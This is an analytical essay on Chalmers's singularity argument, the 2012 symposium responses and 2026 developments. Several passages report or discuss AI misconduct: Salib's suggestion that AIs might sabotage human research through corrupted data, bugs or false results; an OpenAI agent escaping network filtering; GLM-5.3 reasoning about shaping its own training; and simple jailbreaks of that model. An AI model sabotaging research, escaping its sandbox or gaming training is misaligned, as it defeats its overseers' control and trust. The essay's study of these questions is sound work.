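In the symposium, Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. IQ scores were already rising, and culture and the economy were making whole societies more capable. He argued that if these trends continued, they would lead to superintelligence within a few centuries, so the conclusion didn't need an argument about machines designing machines.

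Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time limit, since three centuries of rising IQ scores would add about 90 points, enough at best for AI+. The usual IQ scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, supports his estimate. A score of 190 is six standard deviations above average. If scores follow the bell curve that far out, about one person in a billion reaches it, or eight people alive today. After three centuries, the average person would be about as intelligent as those eight, which is roughly where AI+ begins. This assumes that the rise continues, but it has stalled or reversed in several rich countries.

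Chalmers's reply about culture is less convincing. He granted that the intelligence of communities might have grown by something like the gap between mouse and human, but noted that by Hanson's account this took about 100,000 years. Hanson expected the next such increase within centuries, and Chalmers said Hanson gave no argument for this enormous speed-up.

Hanson did have an argument, based on past growth rates. The human population doubled roughly every 100,000 years under foraging and every thousand years under farming, and the industrial economy doubles about every fifteen years. Growth sped up about a hundredfold and then nearly seventyfold, and another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to two or three months. Hanson has kept to this view. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a forum post that disputes his optimism about AI, quotes him as expecting a transition within the next few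 centuries, after which the economy may double every few months or faster. But two past accelerations are a small basis for predicting a third. And if AI caused the third, Hanson's trend would not be an alternative to Chalmers's route.

Hanson may not need the speed-up. If a society's mental capacity grew in step with its economy, a doubling every fifteen years would multiply it a hundredfold in just under a century. But that might not be superintelligence. An economy can grow a hundredfold by having more people and faster machines do much the same things, and Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence. His AI++ is also an artificial system far more intelligent than any person, and a society could become far more capable without containing one. Hanson thought the capacity of the whole society mattered more, because that is what cures diseases and ends poverty. He may be right about that,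 but he and Chalmers are predicting different things.

### Wars, accidents and disasters that machines cause

Chalmers could not rule out that a global war or a nanotechnology accident would end technological progress before AI or AI+ is developed. The accident he had in mind is "gray goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they consume everything around them. Prinz added disease and environmental destruction. Chalmers answered that such things might or might not happen, and that he was content with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters.

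Whether a disaster counts as a defeater can depend on when it happens. A war that set technology back thirty years would use up a tenth of the three centuries that the equivalence premise might allow for reaching AI. If the same war happened after AI+ arrived, it would use up more than half of the fifty years allowed for reaching AI++.

A conventional war in Taiwan could interrupt AI research for years while leaving most of civilization intact, because a single company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, mainly on the island.

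Chalmers chose long periods to make his premises easier to accept, but they also leave more time for something to go wrong. Suppose that each year carries a 0.1% risk of a disaster that ends technological progress. The chance of avoiding one is 67% over four hundred years and 95% over fifty. People in 2026 expect faster progress, which would make defeaters like asteroids and pandemics less likely to happen in time to stop it.

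Disasters that AI systems cause are different, because faster progress may make them more likely by leaving less time for precautions. They defeat the argument only if they also stop the machines from designing better ones. If machines killed everyone and continued designing better machines, Chalmers's conclusion would still come true.

Chalmers describes a "singularity bomb", an AI+ whose main goal is to destroy the planet and whose secondary goal is to create ever more intelligent systems with the same values until it succeeds. If it destroyed the planet early, there would never be AI++, but AI++ might come first if the planet was hard to destroy.

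### Energy and money

Most feedback loops in nature stop because they run short of something, such as energy, and Chalmers acknowledged that an intelligence explosion might stop for the same reason. But he thought foreseeable energy supplies would probably be enough for many generations of AI+, and AI+ systems would probably find further ways to exploit energy. He expected something similar of money and other social resources. He gave no figures. Winfield gives energy more weight in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, which considers the energy costs of both human-level AI and an intelligence explosion.

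Figures from 2026 allow a rough check. A data centre with AI chips of the mid-2020s performs very roughly 300 billion useful operations per joule. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, Kaplan's upper figure for most of Anthropic's frontier models, therefore uses about 0.09 terawatt-hours (TWh), enough for some 9,000 American homes for a year. Experiments use more energy than the final training run. If the final run is a tenth of the total, as estimated for OpenAI in 2024, developing one generation of models uses about 1 TWh, compared with the roughly 30,000 TWh of electricity the world generates each year.

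One generation is therefore affordable, even without counting the energy needed to run the finished model for customers. Whether many generations are affordable depends on how much more energy each takes than the last. The table starts from 1 TWh and assumes one generation a year:

| Energy compared with the previous generation | Further generations within 1% of world electricity | Further generations within all of it |
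|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 59 | 108 |
| 1.25 times | 25 | 46 |
| 2 times | 8 | 14 |
| 2.5 times | 6 | 11 |
| 10 times | 2 | 4 |

At 10% a generation, a hundredfold increase in intelligence takes 48 generations after the first AI+. Chalmers's claim holds comfortably in the top row but fails in the row for 2.5 times, which is closest to recent practice. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on computing grows about 2.5-fold a year, and if chips improve in energy efficiency about as fast as in value for money, energy use grows about as fast as spending.

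New energy sources would not help much at that rate. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 50,000 times as much power as the world's electricity supply. Even if AI+ systems captured all of it, they would have enough power for only 23 further generations in total, less than half the number they need.

Money would run out at about the same time. An industry that spent $10 billion this year and multiplied its spending by 2.5 every year would spend about $95 trillion a year in ten years, close to the annual output of the world economy.

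Chalmers's claim therefore depends on whether improvements come mainly from better methods or from more hardware. Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains is encouraging for Chalmers. The human brain's efficiency is also encouraging, since at 20 watts the brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, roughly 26,000 times less than the training run. But this doesn't show how soon engineers or their machines will make learning as efficient, and energy use could reach its limits first.

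### When a shortage is not a defeater

If energy ran out, it would not be obvious which part of Chalmers's argument had failed, because he lets a shortage count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. He calls the line between the two blurry but says this won't matter much for his purposes.

Whether a shortage counts as a defeater doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether AI++ will arrive, but it does affect whether the amplification premise is true. If every shortage is a defeater, the premise means only that machines would reach AI++ if they had all the energy and chips they needed, however much that was. This is much easier to believe than what most readers will take the premise to mean.

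If a blockade stops a delivery of chips that a laboratory has already ordered, the blockade is clearly a defeater, because the laboratory still has the ability but has lost the means of using it. Suppose instead that every generation needs 2.5 times as much energy as the last, so that even all the Earth's sunlight would not be enough. That shortage would be a structural obstacle, a form of diminishing returns, and the premise would be false. The capacity itself would be missing, just as people lack the capacity to jump over houses rather than having it and being prevented by gravity from using it.

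A laboratory that needs ten new power stations falls between these cases. The country could build the stations, but they take fifteen years to build and local voters oppose them. The engineers know how to use the power and could have had it if somebody had ordered the stations earlier. Whether the engineers have the capacity to build the next machine depends on what counts as "reasonably favourable circumstances".

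One way to settle such cases is to compare the actual supply of energy, money and chips with what a well-informed person would have expected when the first AI+ appeared. A shortage is a defeater only if the supply is lower than expected. By this test, slow construction and ordinary local opposition count against the amplification premise, because a well-informed person would have expected them, while a war that destroys half the grid does not. The test is still vague, but it prevents a defender of the argument from blaming a foreseeable shortage after the explosion has failed to happen.

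### Prinz and the simulators

Prinz's commentary proposed a much stranger situational defeater, which relies on Bostrom's simulation argument. As Harris explains in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, unless advanced civilizations are unable or unwilling to create simulated worlds with conscious inhabitants, we are probably living in a simulation, because simulated people would greatly outnumber everyone else. If one civilization ran a thousand simulated worlds, each with as many people as its own, only one person in 1,001 would be living outside a simulation.

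In outline, Prinz's argument runs:

1. If an intelligence explosion is likely, one has probably happened already, and the resulting superintelligent beings have created many simulated people.
2. We are therefore probably simulated people ourselves.
3. If we reached AI++, we would threaten the beings who created us.
4. They will therefore probably destroy us before we reach it.

This doesn't contradict Chalmers's premises, since destruction by our creators would be a catastrophe and so a defeater. But it means that the more likely explosions are in general, the less likely we are to have one ourselves, which is awkward for his argument.

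Line 2 needs more support than Prinz's starting point gives it. According to Harris, proponents of the simulation argument recommend giving roughly equal probability to three possibilities (that advanced civilizations are unable to create simulated worlds, that they are unwilling to, and that we are simulated) if there is no reason to believe either of the first two. If explosions are likely, advanced civilizations are probably able to create such worlds. The two remaining possibilities are then about equally likely, which is not enough to conclude that we are "probably" simulated. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers argues only that we cannot rule the hypothesis out.

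In the Reply, Chalmers had some sympathy with Bostrom's argument but disputed line 4. He suggested that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of universes at once to collect statistics, leaving them unwatched overnight. Simulations endanger their creators mainly when the creators observe them, because observation lets out information that a superintelligence inside could use to influence them. If nobody is watching our world, its creators are in little danger from it and have little reason to destroy it. Chalmers concluded that in this case "our future is unthreatened".

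That conclusion is too strong. A simulation left running overnight may well end in the morning, once it has produced the statistics. Its creators could also program it to stop automatically when its inhabitants began to build AI+, which would protect the creators without anyone watching.

If we live in a simulation, its creators might also want to stop us because of the computing power we use. Chalmers notes that the growth of AI inside a virtual world is limited by the computer that runs it. In our case, the creators' computer would have to do the work of every computer we build. An intelligence explosion would greatly increase that work, and they might end the simulation to save energy even if they had nothing to fear from the explosion.

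Schwitzgebel (2024) supports this worry in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*. He argues that if we are in a simulation, we should take seriously the possibility that it is small or brief, in which case our existence depends on things we cannot assess or control.

Creators might also have reasons to leave us alone. Chalmers thought that if people created conscious AI systems in a virtual world, switching off that world would be a form of genocide, and that they could slow its clock instead. If our creators slowed our clock, we would notice nothing, and AI++ would arrive after the same number of our years. They might even want us to reach superintelligence. *Our Reality*, a forum post, imagines that our creator is an AI devoted to making paperclips. It simulates species like ours to sample the superintelligences they build, so it would have to let our explosion begin in order to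 learn anything.

Nobody can say which of these motives would be most common, so any estimate of the risk is largely guesswork. If there were a 25% chance that we are simulated, and an even chance that our creators would stop a simulation like ours before AI++, the chance of this defeater would be one in eight. That would be a substantial risk, but Prinz's argument requires the defeater to be more likely than not.

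## Defeaters that lie in what people and machines want

Chalmers thought that people's or machines' choices were more likely to stop an intelligence explosion than a war or a shortage of energy, which could stop it whatever anyone wanted. He calls a defeater motivational if those who could create a more intelligent system do not want to, or if someone who opposes this prevents them. He counts a ban as motivational because it comes from what somebody wants, even though it is an unfavourable circumstance for a laboratory that has to obey it.

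Chalmers did not argue for this ranking at length, but his reasons are fairly easy to reconstruct. He had already argued for the capacity to create more intelligent systems, and he expected energy and money to last, which leaves disasters and motives as possible defeaters. People have more reason to hesitate as AI+ approaches, whereas an asteroid strike becomes no more likely. Chalmers thought most people might be disinclined to go on "as the event draws closer". He also thought it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters.

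His examples fall into four cases:

| Case | Premise at which it acts | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| People do not want AI or AI+ | Equivalence or extension | Everyone able to build it declines |
| People prevent it | Equivalence or extension, and amplification while people still control the machines | Some people have the power to stop all the others |
| AI+ systems do not want successors | Amplification | Every AI+ able to build one declines, and so do people |
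| AI+ systems prevent successors | Amplification | Some AI+ has power over people and other machines |

Disinclination is the weaker defeater in both pairs, because a few exceptions are enough to undo it. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib estimated that several dozen laboratories worldwide could make new breakthroughs in machine learning. If there were thirty, each independently 95% likely to decide against AI+, the chance that all thirty would decide against it is only 21%. Their decisions would not be independent, since a frightening accident might persuade them all at once. But the fear would have to last for decades, and new laboratories would have to share it.

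### The discussion at West Point

Prevention can succeed even if some people badly want AI+, but someone powerful enough has to enforce it, and governments are the obvious candidates. When Chalmers discussed an intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, somebody asked whether the military or another branch of government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the risks. The consensus was that they would not, because stopping would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. From the US government's standpoint, a Chinese AI+, for example, would be far more dangerous than an American one.

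This reasoning assumes that the rival will go on whatever the United States does. To see how much depends on that, suppose a government rates the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival stops | Rival goes on |
|---|---|---|
| We stop | 8 | 0 |
| We go on | 6 | 4 |

If the rival is certain to go on, going on is better, by 4 to 0. If the rival is certain to stop, stopping is better, by 8 to 6. Stopping is therefore better whenever the chance that the rival stops is above two-thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Salib suggests that AI development may be one. Inspections that made each side confident that the other would stop could then be enough to end the race.

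The 8 becomes a 5 for a government that would rather have AI+ to itself than see nobody have it. Such a government does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. If both governments think this way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both continue although both would prefer that neither did. Confidence that the rival will stop is no longer a reason to stop, and a treaty would have to punish cheating as well as detect it. The West Point discussion supports the view that one state will not stop alone, but it gives much less reason to think that states could never stop together.

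Something like the West Point argument is now public policy. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" in September 2026, saying that the United States was well ahead of China and should stay there. But the same week, he had agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety.

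There is also some evidence of how long one developer's restraint can delay the spread of a dangerous capability. Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to trusted security teams because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about five months later the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, which also has strong cyberattack capabilities. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The delay was still useful, because defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Anthropic's model in those five months.

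Fasano and colleagues work for one of Zhipu's competitors, and Anthropic held back the release of a finished model, not its development. Following is also easier than leading, because a follower knows the result is possible and can study what the leader publishes. So the five months show how quickly a rival can catch up with a leader that keeps going, but not whether the rival would have got there if the leader had stopped.

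### Which pauses and bans are defeaters

A temporary stop can defeat one of Chalmers's premises if it delays the next level of intelligence beyond the time the premise allows. If "decades" means fifty years, a stop that ends well within that period doesn't defeat the premise.

By this standard, OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were delays. In September, an AI agent that was supposed to use a stored copy of the web during a training run found a gap in the network filtering and reached the public internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*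 (2026), after a pause of 11 days, or about 0.06% of fifty years.

It was OpenAI's second halt in three months, and Condon reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again. Even frequent pauses might not be a defeater. If every laboratory stopped for 11 days each month, it would lose 36% of its time, and a step that would have taken 30 years would take 47. More importantly, OpenAI still wanted the more capable models. It stopped so that it could continue more safely, and it chose conditions for resuming that it could meet through its own work.

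Calls for a ban are more ambitious. In October 2025, a statement organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. By September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for a slowdown. These calls are not defeaters, because they don't stop anyone from developing superintelligence. But a prohibition could be a defeater if the major powers enforced it, because scientists might not agree for a century and the public might never approve.

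Whether something counts as a defeater also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project predicted that AI able to replace the best AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "barring a substantial deliberate slowdown", a condition that serves the same purpose as Chalmers's "absent defeaters". A two-year moratorium would defeat that prediction but take up only 4% of Chalmers's fifty years.

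Chalmers thought that governments might use legal, financial or military means to prevent AI or AI+, but he doubted that this could work indefinitely. One reason for doubt is that the technology gets cheaper. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient every year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1,700 in ten years, and inspectors would have to watch far more people. A ban that covered research as well as large training runs would slow this fall in cost, because fewer people would be looking for better algorithms. But it would be harder to enforce, because a researcher with a new idea is much harder to spot than a data centre.

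### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel concluded that people would need a machine to do the enforcing. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he imagined a system perhaps as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or quickly raising its intelligence. It would block technologies that threatened its work, and within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. People would use the time to learn how to make an intelligence explosion go well.

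In his commentary in the symposium, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel presents an AI Nanny as one plausible way for Chalmers's motivational defeaters to come about. He reasons that nobody can halt technology, that small groups can do more and more damage with it, and that people are getting worse at keeping watch. He also thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that would reliably be good for people. He considers a version that would prevent the singularity for ever, but thinks a permanent restriction undesirable.

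The Nanny combines two of the four cases, since people would decide on prevention and an AI+ would carry it out. It would affect the amplification premise, because nobody could build it until the first two premises had come true. A Nanny that worked as planned would hold off AI++ for two hundred years, four times the fifty allowed for that step, so it would be a defeater and not just a delay. Yet Chalmers's conclusion could still come true on time. If a Nanny took over in 2050 and withdrew in 2250, AI++ could follow by 2300, well within four centuries of his paper.

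Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration, but he doubted that the Nanny could stay ahead of ordinary AI. A Nanny needs the right goals and worldwide reach as well as intelligence, so it is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. He expected that by the time a Nanny existed at one level, ordinary AI would exist at the next level up and make the Nanny obsolete. A worldwide project with far more resources than any other might avoid this, but he was not sure that so much coordination was feasible. He also warned that if a single breakaway project finished before the Nanny was ready, the outcome might be worse than if nobody had tried to build a Nanny.

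Goertzel had considered how a Nanny would recognize and stop a technology more intelligent than itself, and answered that it would be like a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. That works only if the Nanny is already the most intelligent system, and Chalmers objects that it probably won't be. Goertzel could reply that a Nanny with robots and surveillance everywhere might hold off a slightly more intelligent rival that had no such resources. But the Nanny could get those resources before it was obsolete only if governments cooperated closely or one power imposed it on the rest. Governments able to cooperate that closely might enforce an ordinary ban, at least for long enough to make the Nanny less urgent.

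Another objection is to Goertzel's claim that a Nanny is easier to build. According to *Nanny AI*, a short wiki entry on the proposal, Muehlhauser and Salamon suggested that making a Nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a superintelligence friendly. Goertzel expected the first advanced AI to have explicit goals that its designers could write down, and he conceded that the job might be much harder if the designers had only a weak understanding of how their system represented things. Designers do have only a weak understanding of how the leading systems of 2026 represent things, so this part of his case is weaker now than in 2011.

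### Why a machine might not build its successor

Chalmers thought AI+ systems might not create successors, either because people had designed them not to or because they were intelligent enough to realize that successors were not in their interests. Many writers assume instead that a capable AI would want to improve itself. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the usual reason, that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more intelligence.

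Salib develops the second possibility. People worry about building a more capable AI because it might have different goals and would be better at achieving them. An AI that builds a more capable AI takes the same risk. If a paperclip-making AI creates a stronger one and sends it to collect steel, the new machine may start by taking apart the old one's hardware. Salib says that talk of an AI's fears and reasons can be read as a metaphor, so long as the system acts as if it had them.

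Salib argues that giving its successor the same goal may not help the first AI. If the goal is "make as many paperclips as you can", each machine gets credit only for its own paperclips, so the two become competitors. Even if they share a single goal and a single score, they may end up valuing different things, because trained systems often learn to pursue something that coincided with their goal in training. In one experiment, an AI learned to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. When it was moved to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. In the same way, an AI rewarded for paperclips might come to value bending metal, while its successor comes to value casting it. The successor would make more paperclips but would fail by the first machine's standard, which is bending metal.

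The AI cannot simply copy its values into the new system, because its learned goals are spread over billions of weights that it can't interpret. Chalmers assumed that values would pass down fairly naturally, so that an AI+ that valued scientific progress would create successors that valued it too. If Salib is right, giving a new system the intended values is as hard for machines as it is for people.

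Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: seeing the risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib thinks each is harder than the one before. Most people can understand the risk, few can advance machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. When he wrote the first version of the paper in May 2023, Salib observed that GPT-4 could already explain the risk, including the risk that one AI poses to another. He therefore predicted that progress would level off at roughly the human level, at least if the AIs had any say, and stay there until someone solved alignment.

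This puts the obstacle one premise earlier than Chalmers does. His third premise relies on machines to build their successors, so their reluctance could be enough to stop the process there. At the second premise, people can do the building, so a reluctant human-level AI would also have to stop them. Salib suggests that AIs might do this by corrupting researchers' data, putting bugs in their code or producing false results.

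### Replies to Salib

Some improvements carry little risk of changing an AI's goals. For example, it could run on faster chips, or make copies of itself and delete them after they finish their work. Salib accepts that faster hardware would be relatively safe, though he thinks a very large increase in speed might also change what a system values. The availability of these safer improvements matters more to someone worried about powerful AI than to someone defending Chalmers's argument, because Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as intelligence. But a large team of fast copies might solve the alignment problem for its own purposes, and would then have no reason to delay riskier improvements.

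An AI may also risk building a successor because waiting is worse. Suppose it expects people to replace it within a year, and gives the replacement a 10% chance of sharing its goals. If a successor it built itself would have a 40% chance, it should build one. Salib mentions that people tend to stop running old models when they have better ones, and treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research. It could equally be a reason for AIs to build their own successors before people replace them.

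An AI might also understand the risk of building a successor and still take it, just as the people who run AI laboratories understand the arguments and go on building. Salib attributes their behavior to the race between them. He thinks AIs could escape a race of their own because there would be few of them, identical copies could predict each other, and they might prove their intentions by showing one another their code. The last suggestion fits badly with the rest of his argument, in which an AI distrusts its successor because nobody can read a trained system's goals from its weights. If so, showing another AI the weights won't prove anything. AIs that do learn to read weights can check their successors too. Copies of one model could still cooperate, but rival companies use different models.

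The largest gap is between the systems Salib describes and those that laboratories use. His argument concerns an AI that pursues its own goals and decides for itself whether to improve. He sets aside systems that people use to improve AI and that have no model of their own goals, though he considers them dangerous. In 2026, AI systems do research on their successors because companies assign it to them, and METR credits them with much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The plateau he predicted has shown no sign of appearing so far, so machine reluctance has not yet acted as a defeater. This doesn't refute him, because he predicted a plateau only if AIs had a say.

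### Models that reason about their own training

An AI could hardly object to a successor with different goals unless it could recognize that training changes what later models do. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research report some evidence of this ability from transcripts of routine tests of GLM-5.3. Occasionally the model reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced in training and become more likely in future. Sometimes it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be. The tests did not mention training or future models, and nobody had tried to elicit this reasoning.

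Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, keep its goals, and act on them later. In the examples they found, the model seemed to protect goals it thought its developers wanted. Their best guess is that the habit came from reinforcement learning, where the model learned to think elaborately about how it would be rewarded. They recommend looking for such reasoning throughout training, because tests of the finished model can miss it.

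This is evidence about only one part of Salib's argument. The model reasoned about how training by people might change it, not about whether to build a more intelligent system, and it did not refuse to help build one. Wanting to influence later models also does not clearly lead to a defeater. An AI that cares what its successors are like could try to prevent them, but it could also work on them eagerly to shape them.

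### Whether one willing AI+ is enough

Defenders of the singularity argue that even if most AI+ systems are reluctant to create more intelligent systems, one that greatly values doing so is enough, and somebody will eventually build it. Chalmers agrees that this may well be right if such a system is the first AI+. If it comes later, he says, other AI+ systems may already be able to control it, which may block the path to AI++.

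The difference can be very large. Suppose that each new AI+ has a 5% chance of wanting successors, and that people eventually build a hundred of them independently. If no AI+ interferes with any other, the chance that at least one wants successors is 99.4%, so the defender is almost certainly right. But if the first AI+ always takes control and settles the matter for the rest, the chance falls to 5%.

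However, being first may not be enough to take control. A system barely more intelligent than the most intelligent person could not police every laboratory in the world. To block a second AI+, the first would need a long lead or a great deal of help from people. If its lead were only a few months, it might be unable to control the second.

Even if an AI+ wants to build a successor, its successors must want to build successors too. If each machine passed on this desire with a probability of 98%, the chance of it lasting through the 48 generations needed at a 10% gain each would be only 38%. Salib's problem also applies here, since a machine's goals might change in training so that it no longer wants to build anything.

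But a machine can build more than one successor. If each willing machine built two, each with an independent 98% chance of being willing, the chance that every line would die out would be about one in 2,400. Willing machines would become more common because unwilling ones would leave no descendants, much as a wish for children survives in a population even though some people don't have it. Reluctance alone therefore looks like a weak defeater among machines, as it does among people. AI+ systems could stop an explosion only if some of them prevented the others from continuing it, and started before the willing ones were too numerous or too intelligent to stop.

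## The 2012 symposium as a whole

Goertzel's AI Nanny was one of 26 responses to Chalmers that the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published in 2012. Awret, who edited them, recalls that the idea came up at a party at the end of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, Arizona, where Chalmers had given a plenary talk on the singularity. He and Chalmers agreed that the talk would suit a special issue with commentaries from several disciplines. Awret invited some contributions, other authors submitted theirs, and there were soon enough for two issues.

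Twenty-eight people wrote the commentaries. Chalmers counted nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among them. The others included an economist, a physicist, a neuroscientist, a psychiatrist and two writers.

### How the commentators divided

Chalmers sorted the commentaries by their attitude to an intelligence explosion:

| Attitude | Commentaries | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse it as likely | About 4 | Hutter, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Tipler |
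| Lean towards it, or discuss it sympathetically | About 11 | Blackmore, Broderick, Corabi and Schneider, Dainton, Goertzel, McCorduck, Shanahan, Shulman and Bostrom, Steinhart, Voorhees, Yampolskiy |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | Dennett, Hanson, Prinz |
| Wholly sceptical | About 7 | Aleksander, Bringsjord, Greenfield, Heylighen, McDermott, Nunn, Plotnitsky |

That makes 25. Chalmers did not classify the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness.

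The count is a poor guide to who accepts which premise. Hanson is counted as a mild sceptic, but Awret reports that he agrees with all three premises. Hanson's complaint was that the conclusion is too weak to be interesting. The count is also not a representative sample of expert opinion, since many contributors wrote because the subject already interested them. Supporters and sceptics also tended to address different questions. All seven wholly sceptical commentaries were about whether there would be an explosion, or AI at all. Only four of the fifteen favourable ones were mainly about that, while the other eleven mostly took the possibility seriously and discussed its consequences.

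Chalmers had tried to make critics say which premise they rejected, and he judged the attempt "partially successful". Of the seven thorough sceptics, only Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky dealt with his arguments in detail. He wrote that the other four expressed their doubts "without really engaging these arguments".

Chalmers was judging his own critics and may have been a little hard on them. Awret was able to match Greenfield's objections to two lines of the emulation argument, and Aleksander's to the amplification premise. But the objections do show where the debate stood in 2012. Greenfield, Heylighen and Nunn mainly worried that a machine would lack something essential to human intelligence, which is a doubt about whether AI could be reached at all. Plotnitsky's detailed objections also concerned that step. Few sceptics said much about what would happen after it, and nobody concentrated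 on the proportionality thesis.

McDermott and Dennett also suggested that people had more important things to discuss. McDermott named environmental catastrophe and nuclear war, and Dennett named our dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that a topic can be worth studying even if another matters more. He thought that if there were even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands for the internet and millions for the environment.

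In a blog post, *Hutter on Singularity*, Hanson wrote that he hadn't learned much new from the first issue, and that the best response besides his own was Hutter's.

### Tipler's argument from physics

Two commentators argued for an explosion on grounds that had nothing to do with Chalmers's premises. One was the physicist Frank Tipler. Tipler (2012), in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, claimed that the known laws of physics guarantee a singularity. He set out much of the reasoning again in Horgan's interview *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* (2024). With the last step as Chalmers reports it, the argument runs:

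1. Black holes slowly evaporate. If one evaporated completely, information would be lost, which quantum mechanics forbids.
2. In a universe that expanded for ever, every black hole would evaporate completely. The universe must therefore collapse before that happens.
3. If the collapsing universe had event horizons, which are boundaries that signals cannot cross, its entropy would have to fall towards zero. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this, so there can be no event horizons.
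4. Only intelligent beings could steer the collapse so as to get rid of the event horizons.
5. No carbon-based life could survive so close to the end, so these beings must be artificial.

Chalmers said he lacked the expertise to assess the physics, but he expected most physicists to question key claims, including the first. In 2004, Stephen Hawking, who discovered that black holes evaporate, gave up the view that this evaporation destroys information. The second step also seems less natural since astronomers found in the late 1990s that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Tipler told Horgan that he had wrongly expected the acceleration to come during the collapse, and called this the worst mistake of his life. He now thinks that future life will control the acceleration.

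Even if the physics is right, the last two steps of Tipler's argument don't yield a singularity. Chalmers pointed out that beings made of something other than carbon need not be artificial, and nothing in the argument shows that they would have to be more intelligent than people. The argument also sets no useful date. A black hole with the mass of the Sun takes roughly 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate, so an intelligence explosion a billion years from now would satisfy Tipler's laws but come far too late for Chalmers's conclusion.

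### Schmidhuber's Gödel machines

Schmidhuber argued that philosophers should discuss the singularity less abstractly, because AI research had nearly reached it. He was thinking of his Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. It searches for these proofs using a description of its own code, hardware and goal, and it can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof search.

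In the interview *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber was asked how likely it was that an AI would raise itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days. He answered "high for the next few decades", mostly because some of his group's work seemed to be "almost there". Chalmers was wary of AI researchers' bold claims about their own frameworks. He had doubts because working Gödel machines lagged so far behind the theory, and he asked for evidence that a version capable of starting an intelligence explosion could be built within a century.

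His caution about the original design has held up. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system would be beneficial, and their system relies on tests instead. A coding agent edits its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. The system archives versions that still work and picks the parents of later versions from that archive. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. The language model inside the agent stayed the same, so the gains came from better tools and procedures around it.

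This experiment bears on Chalmers's argument more directly than the theoretical machine does, because it depends on a small version of the proportionality thesis. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at programming is also better at rewriting itself. To check whether self-improvement was helping, they ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. The system performed better when the improved agents made them, so those agents seem to have been better at making improvements. This doesn't show that the gains would stay large over dozens of generations.

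The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, handmade procedure to choose what to try next, and *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor that can rewrite this procedure too. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another descendant, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly by the success of all the agents descended from it. This is close to the measure Chalmers needs, because his induction depends on how good a system is at producing better systems. An agent's own test score may be a poor measure of that ability.

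### Contracts with machines

Several commentators assumed for the sake of argument that superhuman machines would exist, and asked how people would live with them. Hanson thought that conflict between people and AI+ would resemble the ordinary kind between generations. Older people want to keep their resources and see their values survive, while younger people are often more capable and have their own ideas. Societies already handle this through law, so Hanson recommended contracts in which the older generation pays the younger one to preserve certain loyalties.

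Chalmers saw two problems, both caused by the enormous difference in power between people and AI+ systems. People might have nothing to offer that would give an AI+ system a reason to keep its side of the bargain, and the system might have little reason to respect human law. Both problems depend on the machines' values, so Hanson's approach would still require people to give them suitable ones, the difficult task that contracts were supposed to make less urgent.

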